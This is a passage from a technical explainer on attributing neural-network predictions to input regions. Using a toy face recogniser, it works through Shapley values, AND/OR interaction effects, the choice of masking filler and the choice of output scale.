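| eyes | 0.40 |
| mouth | 0.40 |
| eyes and mouth | 0.40 |

Hiding either region does the full damage of 0.40, so the AND pattern has become an OR pattern. The interaction effect in the damage is 0.40 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0 = −0.40. For the two eyes, hiding one does no damage and hiding both does 0.40, so the OR pattern has become an AND pattern with a positive interaction.

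Game theorists call the table of damage the *dual* of the original game. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, defines it by the formula

damage(S) = score(all regions) − score(all regions except S)

This explains why the Shapley value gives the two pairs the same scores. Covering the regions in one order produces the same changes as uncovering them in the reverse order. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so it is the same whether we compute it from gains or from damage. The damage from hiding the eyes and mouth is numerically identical to the gains from revealing the two eyes, so any method that treats gains and damage alike must give both pairs the same scores.

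A negative interaction effect therefore comes partly from the baseline. It can also come from the scale used to measure the network's confidence, as the next section explains.

### An OR pattern with three regions

Redundancy becomes harder to read from the interaction effects when there are more regions. Suppose the left eye, the right eye or the mouth is enough to raise the confidence from 0.10 to 0.50, and more than one of them adds nothing further. Inclusion-exclusion gives:

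| Group | Effect |
|---|---|
| each single region | 0.40 |
| each pair | −0.40 |
| all three regions | 0.40 |

The seven effects add up to 1.20 − 1.20 + 0.40 = 0.40, as they should. The signs alternate because the pairs subtract too much. The three independent effects count the rise three times, the three pairs remove it three times, and the three-way effect has to put it back once. In general, the pattern is

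0.40 × [1 − (1 − left eye) × (1 − right eye) × (1 − mouth)]

and multiplying out the brackets gives every group with an odd number of regions a plus and every group with an even number a minus.

The three-way effect is positive, but the three regions have no synergy. An OR pattern over ten regions would have 1,023 effects, all of the same size, even though one sentence is enough to state the rule.

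### AND-OR interactions

Li and Zhang shorten such descriptions by allowing two kinds of effect. An AND interaction is the Harsanyi dividend, which counts when all members of the group are visible. An OR interaction counts when at least one member is visible. If a table contains only OR interactions, their sizes are

OR effect(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) × score(all regions except L), summed over every subset L of S

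For the two eyes, this gives −(0.50 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.10) = 0.40. For one eye, it gives the leave-one-out effect, which is 0. A single OR interaction of 0.40 therefore replaces the three AND effects of 0.40, 0.40 and −0.40.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, note that the OR formula turns into the AND formula if you swap the masked and visible states. Some tables take fewer effects to describe with AND interactions than with OR interactions. The eyes and mouth of the first recogniser have one AND interaction of 0.40, but describing them with OR interactions alone takes three effects, 0.40 for each region and −0.40 for the pair.

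A network may contain both patterns, so Li and Zhang split every masked score into two parts:

AND part(T) = ½ × score(T) + p(T)

OR part(T) = ½ × score(T) − p(T)

The two parts add up to the score for any value of p(T), which can differ for each set T of visible regions. The investigator then applies the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second. Any choice of p reproduces the table exactly, so the investigator needs another way to choose p. Li and Zhang search for the values that minimize the sum of the absolute sizes of all the effects. This criterion, known as the *lasso*, tends to reduce many effects to exactly zero.

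For the two eyes, the search starts with p = 0, which divides every score in half. The AND effects are then 0.20 for each eye and −0.20 for the pair, and the pair's OR effect is 0.20. Without the starting score, the absolute values of these effects add up to 0.80. Moving the whole rise into the OR part reduces the sum to 0.40. No split can give a smaller sum, because the effects must add up to the rise of 0.40.

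### When the shortest description is not unique

The lasso relies on the assumption that a network's true pattern is the simplest one. Even if this is correct, several patterns may be equally simple. Suppose the two eyes have independent effects of 0.40 each and no interaction, so that the confidence is 0.90 with both visible. An OR interaction of 0.40 and an AND interaction of 0.40 would together give exactly the same scores, because one visible eye triggers only the OR interaction and two trigger both. Both descriptions have two effects, with absolute sizes that add up to 0.80, so we can't use the number of effects or their total size to tell whether the eyes count separately or are both interchangeable and synergistic.

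Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They extracted AND and OR interactions twice from the same language model for the same sentence, starting the search from different values of p. Only 21 per cent of the 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped. To address this, they extract interactions jointly from several networks trained for the same task and favour those that appear in all of them. This makes the results more consistent, but a shared interaction doesn't necessarily describe any one network correctly, and a network may have peculiarities that an investigator wants to find.

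Noise is another difficulty, because an interaction effect for ten regions adds and subtracts 1,024 scores. Chen and colleagues prove that if each score has a small random error, independent of the others, the variance of an effect among |S| regions is 2^|S| times the variance of one score. For ten regions, this makes the typical error 32 times as large. To keep noise from producing spurious interactions, Li and Zhang let the fitted effects miss each score by up to 5 per cent of the difference between the scores of the complete and blank images. In the example of the two eyes, the permitted error is 0.02. This makes the description shorter, but it no longer reproduces the table exactly.

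Some evidence suggests that short descriptions exist. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, found an average of about 22 strong AND and OR interactions per image in networks that recognise handwritten digits, and about 46 in networks that classify small colour photographs. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) proves that networks have few strong AND interactions under certain conditions. Cheng and colleagues caution that it is hard to check whether a real network meets these conditions, and that the proof does not cover AND and OR interactions used together. Researchers still use the method, for example in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026).

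The Shapley value is the same under either description. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that the Shapley value divides every OR interaction equally among its members, as it does every AND interaction. The OR description gives each eye 0.40/2 = 0.20, and the AND description gives each eye 0.40 − 0.40/2 = 0.20.

The choice does affect the score that Zheng and colleagues propose for a group of regions. The group gets a proportional share of each AND and OR interaction that includes all its members. If the two eyes are described as having independent effects of 0.40 each, the pair scores 0 because no interaction includes both. If the same effects are described as one AND and one OR interaction, the pair scores 0.80.

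### Convex games

Game theorists have a name for games in which players never make each other redundant. A game is *convex* if, for any two sets of regions A and B,

score(A) + score(B) ≤ score(A ∪ B) + score(A ∩ B)

where A ∪ B contains the regions in either set and A ∩ B those in both. In a convex game, the amount that a region adds never falls when more regions are already visible. The two eyes break this rule, because the left eye adds 0.40 to a blank face and nothing once the right eye is visible.

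Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, connect convexity to interactions between pairs. For regions i and j and any set T of other visible regions, they define

pairwise interaction(i, j, T) = score(T, i and j) − score(T and i) − score(T and j) + score(T)

They prove that a game is convex if and only if none of these interactions is negative. The result follows easily from the rule about what a region adds, which Pintér described in 2008 as already well known.

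When T is empty, the pairwise interaction is the pair's Harsanyi dividend. Otherwise it also includes the dividends of larger groups. In the OR pattern with three regions, the left and right eyes have a pairwise interaction of −0.40 when the mouth is hidden and 0 when it is visible. The three-way dividend is positive only because the redundancy between the eyes disappears once the mouth has produced the whole rise. Pairwise interactions are therefore a better guide to redundancy in this example than the alternating signs of the dividends.

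A game can be convex even if it has a negative dividend. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) calls a game *positive* if it has no negative dividends, which is a stricter condition than convexity. Suppose three regions have a dividend of 0.20 for each pair and −0.10 for all three. Each pairwise interaction is 0.20 when the third region is hidden and 0.10 when it is visible, so the game is convex but not positive.

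Chang and colleagues use pairwise interactions to rewrite the Shapley value:

Shapley(i) = independent effect of i + Σ [|T|! × (n − 1 − |T|)! / n!] × pairwise interaction(i, j, T)

The sum covers every other region j and every set T that contains neither i nor j. The formula comes from supposing that the regions appear in a random order. When region i appears, it adds its independent effect, plus the change in that effect caused by each region that came earlier. The factorial factor is the probability that the regions in T appear first, then j, and i at some point after j.

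Each of the two eyes gets 0.40 + ½ × (−0.40) = 0.20, so redundancy lowers its score below its independent effect of 0.40. In the first recogniser, each eye gets 0 + (1/3 + 1/6) × 0.40 = 0.20, where the two fractions are the weights for T without and with the nose. Interactions cannot lower a region's Shapley value below its independent effect in a convex game, but they can in other games.

### Why a large contribution can get a small score

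Chang and colleagues argue that the Shapley value undervalues redundant inputs. Their first example has eight players, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Player 8 can raise the output by 7 and player 4 by only 4, but player 8 has a Shapley value of 10/4 and player 4 has 13/4. We can see why by building up each maximum from zero. Any of players 5 to 8 could supply the first 6 units of the second maximum, so they share the credit equally and get 1.5 each. Only player 8 can supply the last unit, which brings its total to 2.5. In the first maximum, the four players share only the first unit, and player 4 gets all of the other 3, for a total of 3.25.

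Such functions are common in image networks. A max pooling layer keeps only the strongest of several neighbouring activations, so one strong activation can make the others redundant.

Their second example uses the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which levels off as its input grows:

10 × σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10 × σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄)

Player 1 alone raises the output by 4.99, and player 3 alone raises it by 3.81. But either player 1 or player 2 is enough to bring the first sigmoid close to its maximum, so the two have a strong negative interaction. Player 1 therefore has a Shapley value of only 2.51, compared with 3.73 for player 3.

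Chang and colleagues blame completeness for these results. In a convex game, there is always a way to divide the total so that every group gets at least what it could achieve alone. This can fail when the game isn't convex. Each of the two eyes, for example, would have to get at least 0.40, but there is only 0.40 to share. Chang and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption of rational players who choose to cooperate no longer holds. This is a reason to question completeness as a rule for paying people, but less of a reason to question it for parts of a photograph, which make no choices.

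Whether the scores are too low also depends on their purpose. If player 8 leaves, one of the players worth 6 takes over and the output falls by only 1. If player 4 leaves, the output falls by 3. The Shapley value ranks these two players correctly for someone who wants to know whose departure would lower the output more.

### Adding up only the positive interactions

The remedy that Chang and colleagues propose, *Aggregated Positive Interactions* (API), uses the same formula as the Shapley value but replaces every negative pairwise interaction with zero. In a convex game there are none to replace, so the two methods agree. In the two examples they do not:

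| Player | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, max example | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 8, max example | 7 | 1 | 2.50 | 7 |
| 1, sigmoid example | 4.99 | 0.02 | 2.51 | 4.99 |
| 3, sigmoid example | 3.81 | 3.66 | 3.73 | 3.81 |

API matches the effect of each region alone because neither example has positive interactions. It improves on revealing one region at a time only when regions interact positively. For the eyes and mouth in the first recogniser, it gives each region 0.20 instead of zero. For the two eyes, it gives each 0.40.

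Chang and colleagues also tested API on image networks. They divided each photograph into 400 patches and added these to a blank image in order of score until the network's output nearly matched its output for the complete photograph. This took an average of 203 patches with API, about half the photograph, compared with 272 with KernelSHAP, 282 with the researchers' own estimate of the Shapley value and 343 with Integrated Gradients. When they instead measured the output after adding or removing a fixed share of the patches, KernelSHAP sometimes did better than API.

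The scores no longer add up to the prediction. The two eyes' scores total 0.80 for a rise of 0.40, and the eight players' scores in the max example total 32 for an output of 11. API scores can rank the regions of one photograph, but they can't show what fraction of the confidence came from each. Averages over many photographs would also give extra credit to regions that often have substitutes.

API also violates linearity. Adding an AND pattern of 0.40 to an OR pattern of 0.40 gives two independent effects of 0.40, one for each eye. API gives each eye 0.20 for the AND pattern and 0.40 for the OR pattern, a total of 0.60, but only 0.40 when it is applied to the sum of the two patterns.

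A more serious cost is that some negative interactions are not redundancy at all. Suppose a photograph shows the right person's eyes above a mouth distorted by a grimace, and the network's confidence is

confidence = 0.10 + 0.60 × eyes − 0.30 × eyes × mouth

The mouth has no effect alone, but it lowers the confidence from 0.70 to 0.40 when the eyes are visible. Its Shapley value is −0.15, which at least shows that it counts against the match. API gives it zero, the same score as a region that the network ignores. These two kinds of interaction are both negative, so their sign alone can't distinguish them. A later section describes labels designed to do this.

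Kelly and Chockler found opposing effects in a real network. ResNet50 identified a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60 when given a complete photograph, but about 0.76 when given only a selected part of it. The network also classified some of the remaining pixels as a washbasin when given them alone, yet adding them to the selected part lowered its confidence to 0.60. In another photograph, the network recognised a ladybug from a small set of pixels, but changed its answer to a newt when a few more pixels from the same photograph were added.

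Chang and colleagues acknowledge that removing all negative interactions can misrepresent an input when a fall in the output is meaningful. They suggest softer versions of API that keep part of each negative interaction. For face recognition, this matters most when an investigator wants to know why a network failed to recognise someone, because the investigator then needs to find the regions that lowered the network's confidence.

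## How regions, masking and the output scale change the result

Before calculating any of these effects or scores, an investigator must decide where to draw the regions' borders, what to put in place of a hidden region, and which output number to explain. Each decision can change the result even when the network and the photograph stay the same. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them along with the scores.

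### Splitting the eyes in two

The invented recogniser treats the eyes as one region. Suppose the investigator draws a separate region around each eye, and the network needs both of them along with the mouth:

confidence = 0.10 + 0.20 × nose + 0.40 × left eye × right eye × mouth

Hiding both eyes still lowers the confidence by 0.40. But the interaction effect now involves three regions, so the Shapley value assigns each a third of it, or 0.133. The eyes together get 0.267 instead of 0.20, and the mouth drops from 0.20 to 0.133. If the investigator divided the eyes into nine pieces and the network's prediction depended on all of them, the eyes would get 0.36 and the mouth 0.04.

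More borders do not always mean more credit. The result depends on how the pieces work together:

| The eyes' role in the effect of 0.40 | Eyes together | Mouth |
|---|---|---|
| one undivided region | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| both eyes needed | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| each eye supplies half | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| either eye is enough | 0.133 | 0.267 |

The borders between regions also determine what counts as an interaction. Merging the eyes and mouth into one region, as Sivill and Flach do, leaves the recogniser with no interactions.

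Integrated Gradients avoids the problem because a region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, wherever the borders run. Suppose the network multiplies the strengths of the left eye, right eye and mouth as they fade in. If each is a separate region, each gets a third of the 0.40, so the two eyes together get 0.267. If the eyes are one region, left eye × right eye becomes eyes² because both eyes fade in together, and the eyes still get 0.267, as in the earlier calculation for eyes² × mouth.

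The *Banzhaf value*, which Lionel Penrose introduced in 1946 to study voting, partly avoids this problem. It averages what a region adds to every set of other regions, weighting all sets equally. Zheng and colleagues show that each member of a group S receives 1/2^(|S|−1) of the group's effect. The eyes get half of 0.40 as one region and a quarter each as two, so their total is 0.20 either way. The total stays the same only when two regions merge into one. The mouth's score still falls from 0.20 to 0.10 when the eyes are split, and the scores then add up to 0.50 instead of 0.60.

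### A group's score and its members' scores

Zheng and colleagues speak of a conflict of attributions when a group's score, with the group treated as a single input, differs from the sum of its members' scores. They explain such conflicts with the group score introduced in the previous section, which for a group S is

group score(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) × [AND effect of T + OR effect of T]

The sum covers every group T that contains all of S. They then prove that the members' Shapley values add up to this score plus a remainder:

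remainder = Σ (number of members of S in T / |T|) × [AND effect of T + OR effect of T]

This second sum covers every T that contains some but not all members of S. On this account, conflicts come from interactions that involve only part of the group.

This explanation does not account for the split eyes. The only interaction that involves them includes both, so the remainder is zero and the group score is 2/3 × 0.40 = 0.267, the sum of their two Shapley values. Merging the eyes into one region and recalculating gives a Shapley value of 0.20. The results differ because the group score formula counts the eyes as two of the three members that share the effect, and merging them makes them one of two.

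| Group | Sum of members' Shapley values | Shapley value as one region | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| left eye and right eye | 0.267 | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| nose and mouth | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| both eyes and mouth | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The nose and mouth show the opposite mismatch. Merging them changes nothing, but their group score is zero because no interaction includes both. The theorem is correct for the score as Zheng and colleagues define it, but that score does not measure the effect of redrawing the regions. It is more useful for testing whether the network uses a group as a unit, and for that purpose zero is the correct score for the nose and mouth.

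Their three measures of a group's faithfulness serve this purpose, and all run from 0 to 1. The first, R, splits one member's Shapley value into the part from interactions containing the whole group and the part from all other effects, then divides the absolute size of the first part by the sum of the two absolute sizes. The second, R′, takes the absolute size of every interaction before adding, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel. The third, Q, does the same for the group as a whole.

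In the study-room example, 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, the group of all three objects has a Q of 2/5, because 3 of the 5 points come from the book alone. R is 1 for the desk and for the lamp but only 0.18 for the book.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the measures on networks trained to reproduce 20 functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.95 for groups that the interactions always included whole, 0.59 for groups that they sometimes split, and 0.01 for groups that they never included whole. In tests of the language model BERT-large on sentences from film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.74, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "blair witch" in half, had a Q of 0.43. For small colour photographs, groups of regions that people chose as recognisable parts, such as a horse's head, scored higher than random groups.

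The group score was also applied to groups of ten stones, selected by professional players, in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Some of the patterns that mattered to the program did not match the intuitions of the five expert players consulted.

None of these experiments used faces, and the measures alone cannot determine the borders between regions. In the recogniser with split eyes, Q is 1 for the two eyes and also for the left eye and the mouth, because the single interaction contains both pairs. A person has to decide that two eyes make a more sensible region than an eye and a mouth.

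### What replaces a hidden region

Masking a nose means replacing it with something else, and the replacement determines what the comparison measures. Using black pixels compares the photograph with one that has a dark patch where the nose was. Blurring keeps the nose's rough colour and shape, so it tests how much the fine detail matters. Substituting the nose of an average face tests how much this person's nose differs from an ordinary one. Using a generative model to fill in a plausible nose that fits the rest of the picture tests what the score would be if the person had that nose instead.

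*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes what several fillers erase and leave behind. Black removes colour and structure completely, but the flat patch may itself influence the network's output. White does the same and contrasts most with dark features, such as dark hair. Blur usually preserves a region's average colour and can mix in some colour from just outside it. Random noise avoids a perfectly flat patch but adds visible static, so the paper also tries blurring the noise. Another filler changes each colour to its opposite but keeps the shapes, which isolates the effect of colour.

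An incomplete filler can turn an interaction effect into independent effects. Suppose blurring leaves each region of the invented recogniser at half strength, and the formula holds for such values. The blurred face then scores 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, and inclusion-exclusion gives:

| Quantity | Black filler | Blur that leaves half strength |
|---|---|---|
| starting score | 0.10 | 0.30 |
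| nose | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| eyes | 0 | 0.10 |
| mouth | 0 | 0.10 |
| eyes and mouth together | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The eyes now have an independent effect because the blurred mouth still supplies half the input that their effect depends on. Sarpong and Commey give an extreme case with the function x₁ × x₂, where both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input doesn't change, so the second gets all the credit. They regard both results as valid because each reflects a different comparison.

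Tokas and colleagues choose the filler separately for each image. A vision-language model, which represents pictures and text in the same way, estimates which filler best removes a concept such as smiling. They tested the method on classifiers trained to label celebrity photographs as male or as attractive. For one network, the method's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with reference scores, compared with 0.32 for TCAV, an older method. But they obtained the reference scores by blacking out annotated parts of the face, so those scores depend on a filler too. They acknowledge that this could favour their method and ran a further experiment to address it.

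Choosing a new filler for each image could by itself produce an apparent interaction between the eyes and mouth, because the calculation combines four scores and the filler would differ between them.

Some networks can be tested without filler. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to control which patches influence one another. In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) block attention to the hidden patches, so the network computes its output without them. They point out that filler can add new features to an image as well as remove old ones, which alters both Shapley values and interactions. Convolutional networks can't leave out patches in this way, because they process the whole grid of pixels. Hiding part of the input is easier with language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt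 Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes replacing a word with a special mask token, which stands for a missing word.

### A nose on a blank face

The independent effect of the nose is the network's score for an image containing only a nose minus its score for a blank image. A training set of ordinary photographs probably includes neither kind of image, so these scores may reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images more than how it uses noses. The leave-one-out effect compares a complete face with a face that has one part hidden. Both are much closer to ordinary photographs, in which sunglasses or scarves sometimes hide part of a face.

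In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured this difference on photographs of objects. They used two standard tests of attribution methods. *Deletion* starts with the complete image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good method makes the output fall quickly. *Insertion* starts with only filler and restores the same pixels. They measured how unfamiliar an image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation.

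On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were unfamiliar by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from familiar ones. If the same holds for faces, the nose's leave-one-out effect is more trustworthy than its independent effect. Calculating an interaction effect for several regions requires scores for images with few regions visible and for images with nearly all of them visible.

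The filler also changed which attribution method seemed best. In a test of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images with 11 fillers, the deletion ranking shifted considerably from one filler to another. The insertion ranking was steadier, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to the starting image, which is unlike the network's training images and so favours whichever method most quickly produces an image that resembles them.

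They prove that the best method depends on how the pixels are changed, even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Replacing a pixel with zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, so the best ranking uses that product, as Gradient × Input does. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the output by the weight times the noise, so the best ranking uses the weights alone.

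None of the 11 fillers both removed information well and kept the images familiar. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class when the entire image was filler. A blank image is therefore not necessarily neutral, and the starting score may include evidence from the filler itself. To create a filler without such evidence, Picard and colleagues search for an image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. This filler balanced removing information and keeping images familiar better than the others, but each network needs its own, which makes networks harder to compare.

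Generated filler addresses the unfamiliarity directly. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it for keeping altered images plausible and lists medical uses, such as painting healthy tissue over a lesion. Picard and colleagues object that generated filler can restore the evidence that the mask removed. In their example, a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and the generator paints snow whether the investigator masks the snow or the dog. Similarly, if a person's right eye is masked but the left is visible, the generator may paint a matching right eye, and the score will then barely change even if the network relies on both.

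Other comparisons give a mixed picture of how much the filler matters:

- In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of networks that detect generated images, switching from blur to the average colour reordered the attribution methods. The sample of images did not explain the change, but the measured advantages were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.
- *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compared three fillers for medical images, including the pixel-by-pixel average of healthy training images, the medical counterpart of an average face. The results varied with the filler, and the researchers found no clear criterion for choosing one. Even a reference explanation built to contain no false attributions did not consistently come out among the best, so they stopped treating such tests as a meaningful measure in their setting.
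- *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines with a variant of Integrated Gradients and found effects that depended on the network, with no consistent pattern. On one network, the deletion scores for four baselines of plain or random colour differed by less than 0.001.

The last result suggests that switching between plain colours matters less than switching between plain colour, blur and generated content. It does not show that the attribution scores stayed the same, because different scores can do equally well on a deletion test.

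The choice of filler depends partly on the purpose. Painting dark lenses over the eyes tests how sunglasses affect recognition. An average face is better suited to finding which details distinguish one person from others. Replacing a nose with an average one may add evidence for somebody else, so the score could fall further than it would with a black patch.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

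An investigator can also fill hidden regions with material from other photographs and average the resulting scores. *Marginal replacement* takes the material from randomly chosen photographs, whatever the visible regions look like. *Conditional replacement* takes it only from photographs that match the visible regions. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the features are statistically independent.

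Suppose that everyone's eyes are visible in a collection of photographs, and half the people wear surgical masks that cover both the nose and the mouth. With the eyes visible, the recogniser's formula becomes a plain sum:

confidence = 0.10 + 0.20 × nose + 0.40 × mouth

To explain the score of an uncovered face, the investigator calculates the average score given what is known about the photograph:

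| Known to be uncovered | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| nose | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| mouth | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| nose and mouth | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Marginal replacement gives the nose an effect of 0.10 and the mouth 0.20, with no interaction. These are half the coefficients in the formula, because each region is already uncovered in half the photographs. Conditional replacement gives each region an effect of 0.30 and the pair an interaction effect of −0.30. The nose and mouth are always uncovered together in this collection, so seeing the second region adds no information. This redundancy comes entirely from the photographs, since the formula adds the two regions' contributions.

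Marginal replacement reaches 0.50 because it includes faces with an uncovered nose above a covered mouth, which do not occur in the collection. It describes how the network responds when someone changes a region, even if the resulting image is unrealistic, whereas conditional replacement describes how informative a region is among realistic images. Marginal replacement is therefore the appropriate method for explaining the network's own behaviour, though results from unfamiliar images need caution. Exact conditional replacement is impossible for photographs because no two share the same pixels, but a generative model can approximate it by filling gaps to match the rest of the face.

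Oh compared the two kinds of replacement on six tabular datasets, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. For conditional replacement, Oh drew values from the rows most similar to the one being explained. The kind of replacement moderately affected the ranking of features, but it changed the share of the explanation due to interactions by at most 0.07. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, ranged from 0.47 for California house prices to 0.82 for medical insurance costs. Strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, changed most.

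In a separate test on synthetic data with correlated inputs, marginal replacement was better at finding the pair that truly interacted. Oh uses marginal replacement by default and recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

### The same evidence in probability and log-odds

Researchers do not agree on which output to explain. Oh uses the probability of the predicted class. Sarpong and Commey use the raw score that a network calculates before converting its outputs into probabilities. Zheng and colleagues use the *log-odds*, which for a probability p are

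log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Sumiyasu and colleagues describe log-odds as the typical choice for applying Shapley values to image classifiers, but they define their own task using a confidence between 0 and 1.

A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and probabilities near 0 or 1 have large negative or positive log-odds. Suppose the eyes and the mouth each add exactly 2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is visible. They have no interaction on that scale, but their interaction in probability depends on where the blank photograph starts:

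| Log-odds of blank photograph | Probability, blank | Probability, eyes or mouth | Probability, both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The curve that converts log-odds to probability is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose each region adds 2 to the log-odds. Starting from −4, the first region raises the probability slightly and the second raises it much more, so together they seem synergistic. Starting from 0, the first region produces most of the possible increase before the curve levels off, so the second seems redundant. The same levelling off lowered some Shapley values in the previous section. The starting point is the score of the filler image, so changing the filler can reverse the sign of the interaction even if each region still adds 2.

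The conversion also works in the other direction. In log-odds, the invented recogniser's scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 become −2.20, −0.85, 0 and 0.85. Inclusion-exclusion then gives these effects:

| Group | Effect in probability | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| nose | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| eyes and mouth | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| nose, eyes and mouth | 0 | −0.50 |
| all other groups | 0 | 0 |

The nose raises the probability by 0.20 whichever other regions are visible. On the log-odds scale, it adds 1.35 on a blank face but only 0.85 when the eyes and mouth are visible, and the difference of −0.50 is the three-way effect. The nose, used here as the example of a region with an independent effect, therefore has one only on the probability scale.

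Changing the scale also breaks the tie between the Shapley values, which were all 0.20. In log-odds, the value is 1.18 for the nose and 0.93 each for the eyes and mouth. The leave-one-out effects are still larger for the eyes and mouth (1.69 each) than for the nose (0.85). Their order can't change on any scale that rises with the confidence, because each effect is the same complete score minus one masked score. Shapley values average differences from different parts of the scale, so their order can change.

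### Choosing a scale

Probability suits questions about the network's confidence, such as how much it drops when someone covers their mouth, and readers can interpret the answer directly. But two regions with strong evidence will almost always look redundant, because the probability with both visible cannot exceed 1.

Log-odds suit questions about evidence. If two pieces of evidence are independent both when the photograph shows the right person and when it shows someone else, then by Bayes' rule each multiplies the odds by its own factor, so their effects add in log-odds. A negative interaction on this scale cannot be explained only by confidence approaching its ceiling. But log-odds exaggerate differences at the extremes. Raising a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than raising it from 0.50 to 0.90, so a few nearly certain predictions can dominate an average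 over many photographs.

The raw score for one person differs from both because a region can raise it without helping to distinguish that person from anyone else. In a network that chooses among 512 people, the log-odds for a person equal that person's raw score minus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each of the other 511 scores. A region that raised all 512 raw scores equally would therefore get a positive attribution for the raw score and zero for the log-odds or probability.

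Verification systems usually produce a cosine similarity, which is not a probability and can be negative, so its log-odds are not defined. The similarity is the natural number to explain when a system compares it with a threshold. But computing it requires dividing by the lengths of the templates, which can create interactions.

Suppose a template has only two numbers. The reference photograph has the template (1, 0) and the blank photograph has (0, 1), while the eyes and the mouth each add (1, 0):

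| Visible regions | Template | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 1) | 0 |
| eyes | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| mouth | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| eyes and mouth | (2, 1) | 0.89 |

The regions' contributions to the template add up, but their interaction effect on the similarity is 0.89 − 0.71 − 0.71 + 0, or −0.52 when calculated from the unrounded values. An investigator who wants to know how the network builds its templates could use only the numerator of the cosine formula. It is 0 with neither region, 1 with either region alone and 2 with both, so there is no interaction. This would not explain the system's decision, which depends on the cosine.

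### Interactions that remain on every scale

Some interactions disappear when the output is rescaled. Dividing each cosine similarity s in the last example by √(1 − s²) turns the four values into 0, 1, 1 and 2, which removes the interaction without changing the order of the scores. Some increasing rescaling can remove the interaction between any single pair of regions if each region moves the score in the same direction whether the other is visible or hidden.

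Switching to another increasing output scale can't remove the interaction between the eyes and mouth in the invented recogniser. Uncovering the eyes raises the score when the mouth is visible and has no effect when the mouth is covered. An increasing scale keeps equal scores equal and higher scores higher, so the interaction is positive on every such scale. The interaction between the two interchangeable eyes of the previous section is always negative, because the second eye never adds anything to the first.

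With more than two regions, it may be impossible to remove an interaction by changing the output scale, even if every region always raises the score. Suppose the eyes alone and the nose alone both give a confidence of 0.30, but adding the mouth gives 0.60 with the eyes and 0.50 with the nose. If the effects were additive on some increasing scale, the eyes and the nose would have equal effects on that scale, so adding the mouth to either would give the same score. This is impossible because any increasing scale keeps 0.60 above 0.50.

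These conclusions are weaker in practice because real networks rarely produce exact ties. If the eyes alone and the mouth alone each gave 0.101 instead of 0.10, a scale that stretched the gap between 0.10 and 0.101 enough could remove the interaction between the eyes and the mouth. Such a scale would be absurd, but ruling it out requires judging which scales are reasonable.

If a region's effect changes direction between contexts, and the change is larger than the noise in the scores, it can be identified without deciding which output scale to use. Suppose a grimacing mouth raises the confidence from 0.10 to 0.15 on a blank face but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.40 when the eyes are visible. The mouth then counts for the match on the blank face and against it when the eyes are visible, whether the output is measured in probability, log-odds or any other increasing scale.

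## Reporting interaction effects without dividing them

An *interaction index* is a rule that gives scores to pairs or larger groups of regions. It lets an investigator report that the eyes and mouth of the invented recogniser add 0.40 together, without dividing that amount between them. For three regions, the Harsanyi dividends already do this. But twenty regions have more than a million dividends, so most indices score no groups larger than pairs or triples, and they differ in how they handle the effects of larger groups.

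### Scoring a pair

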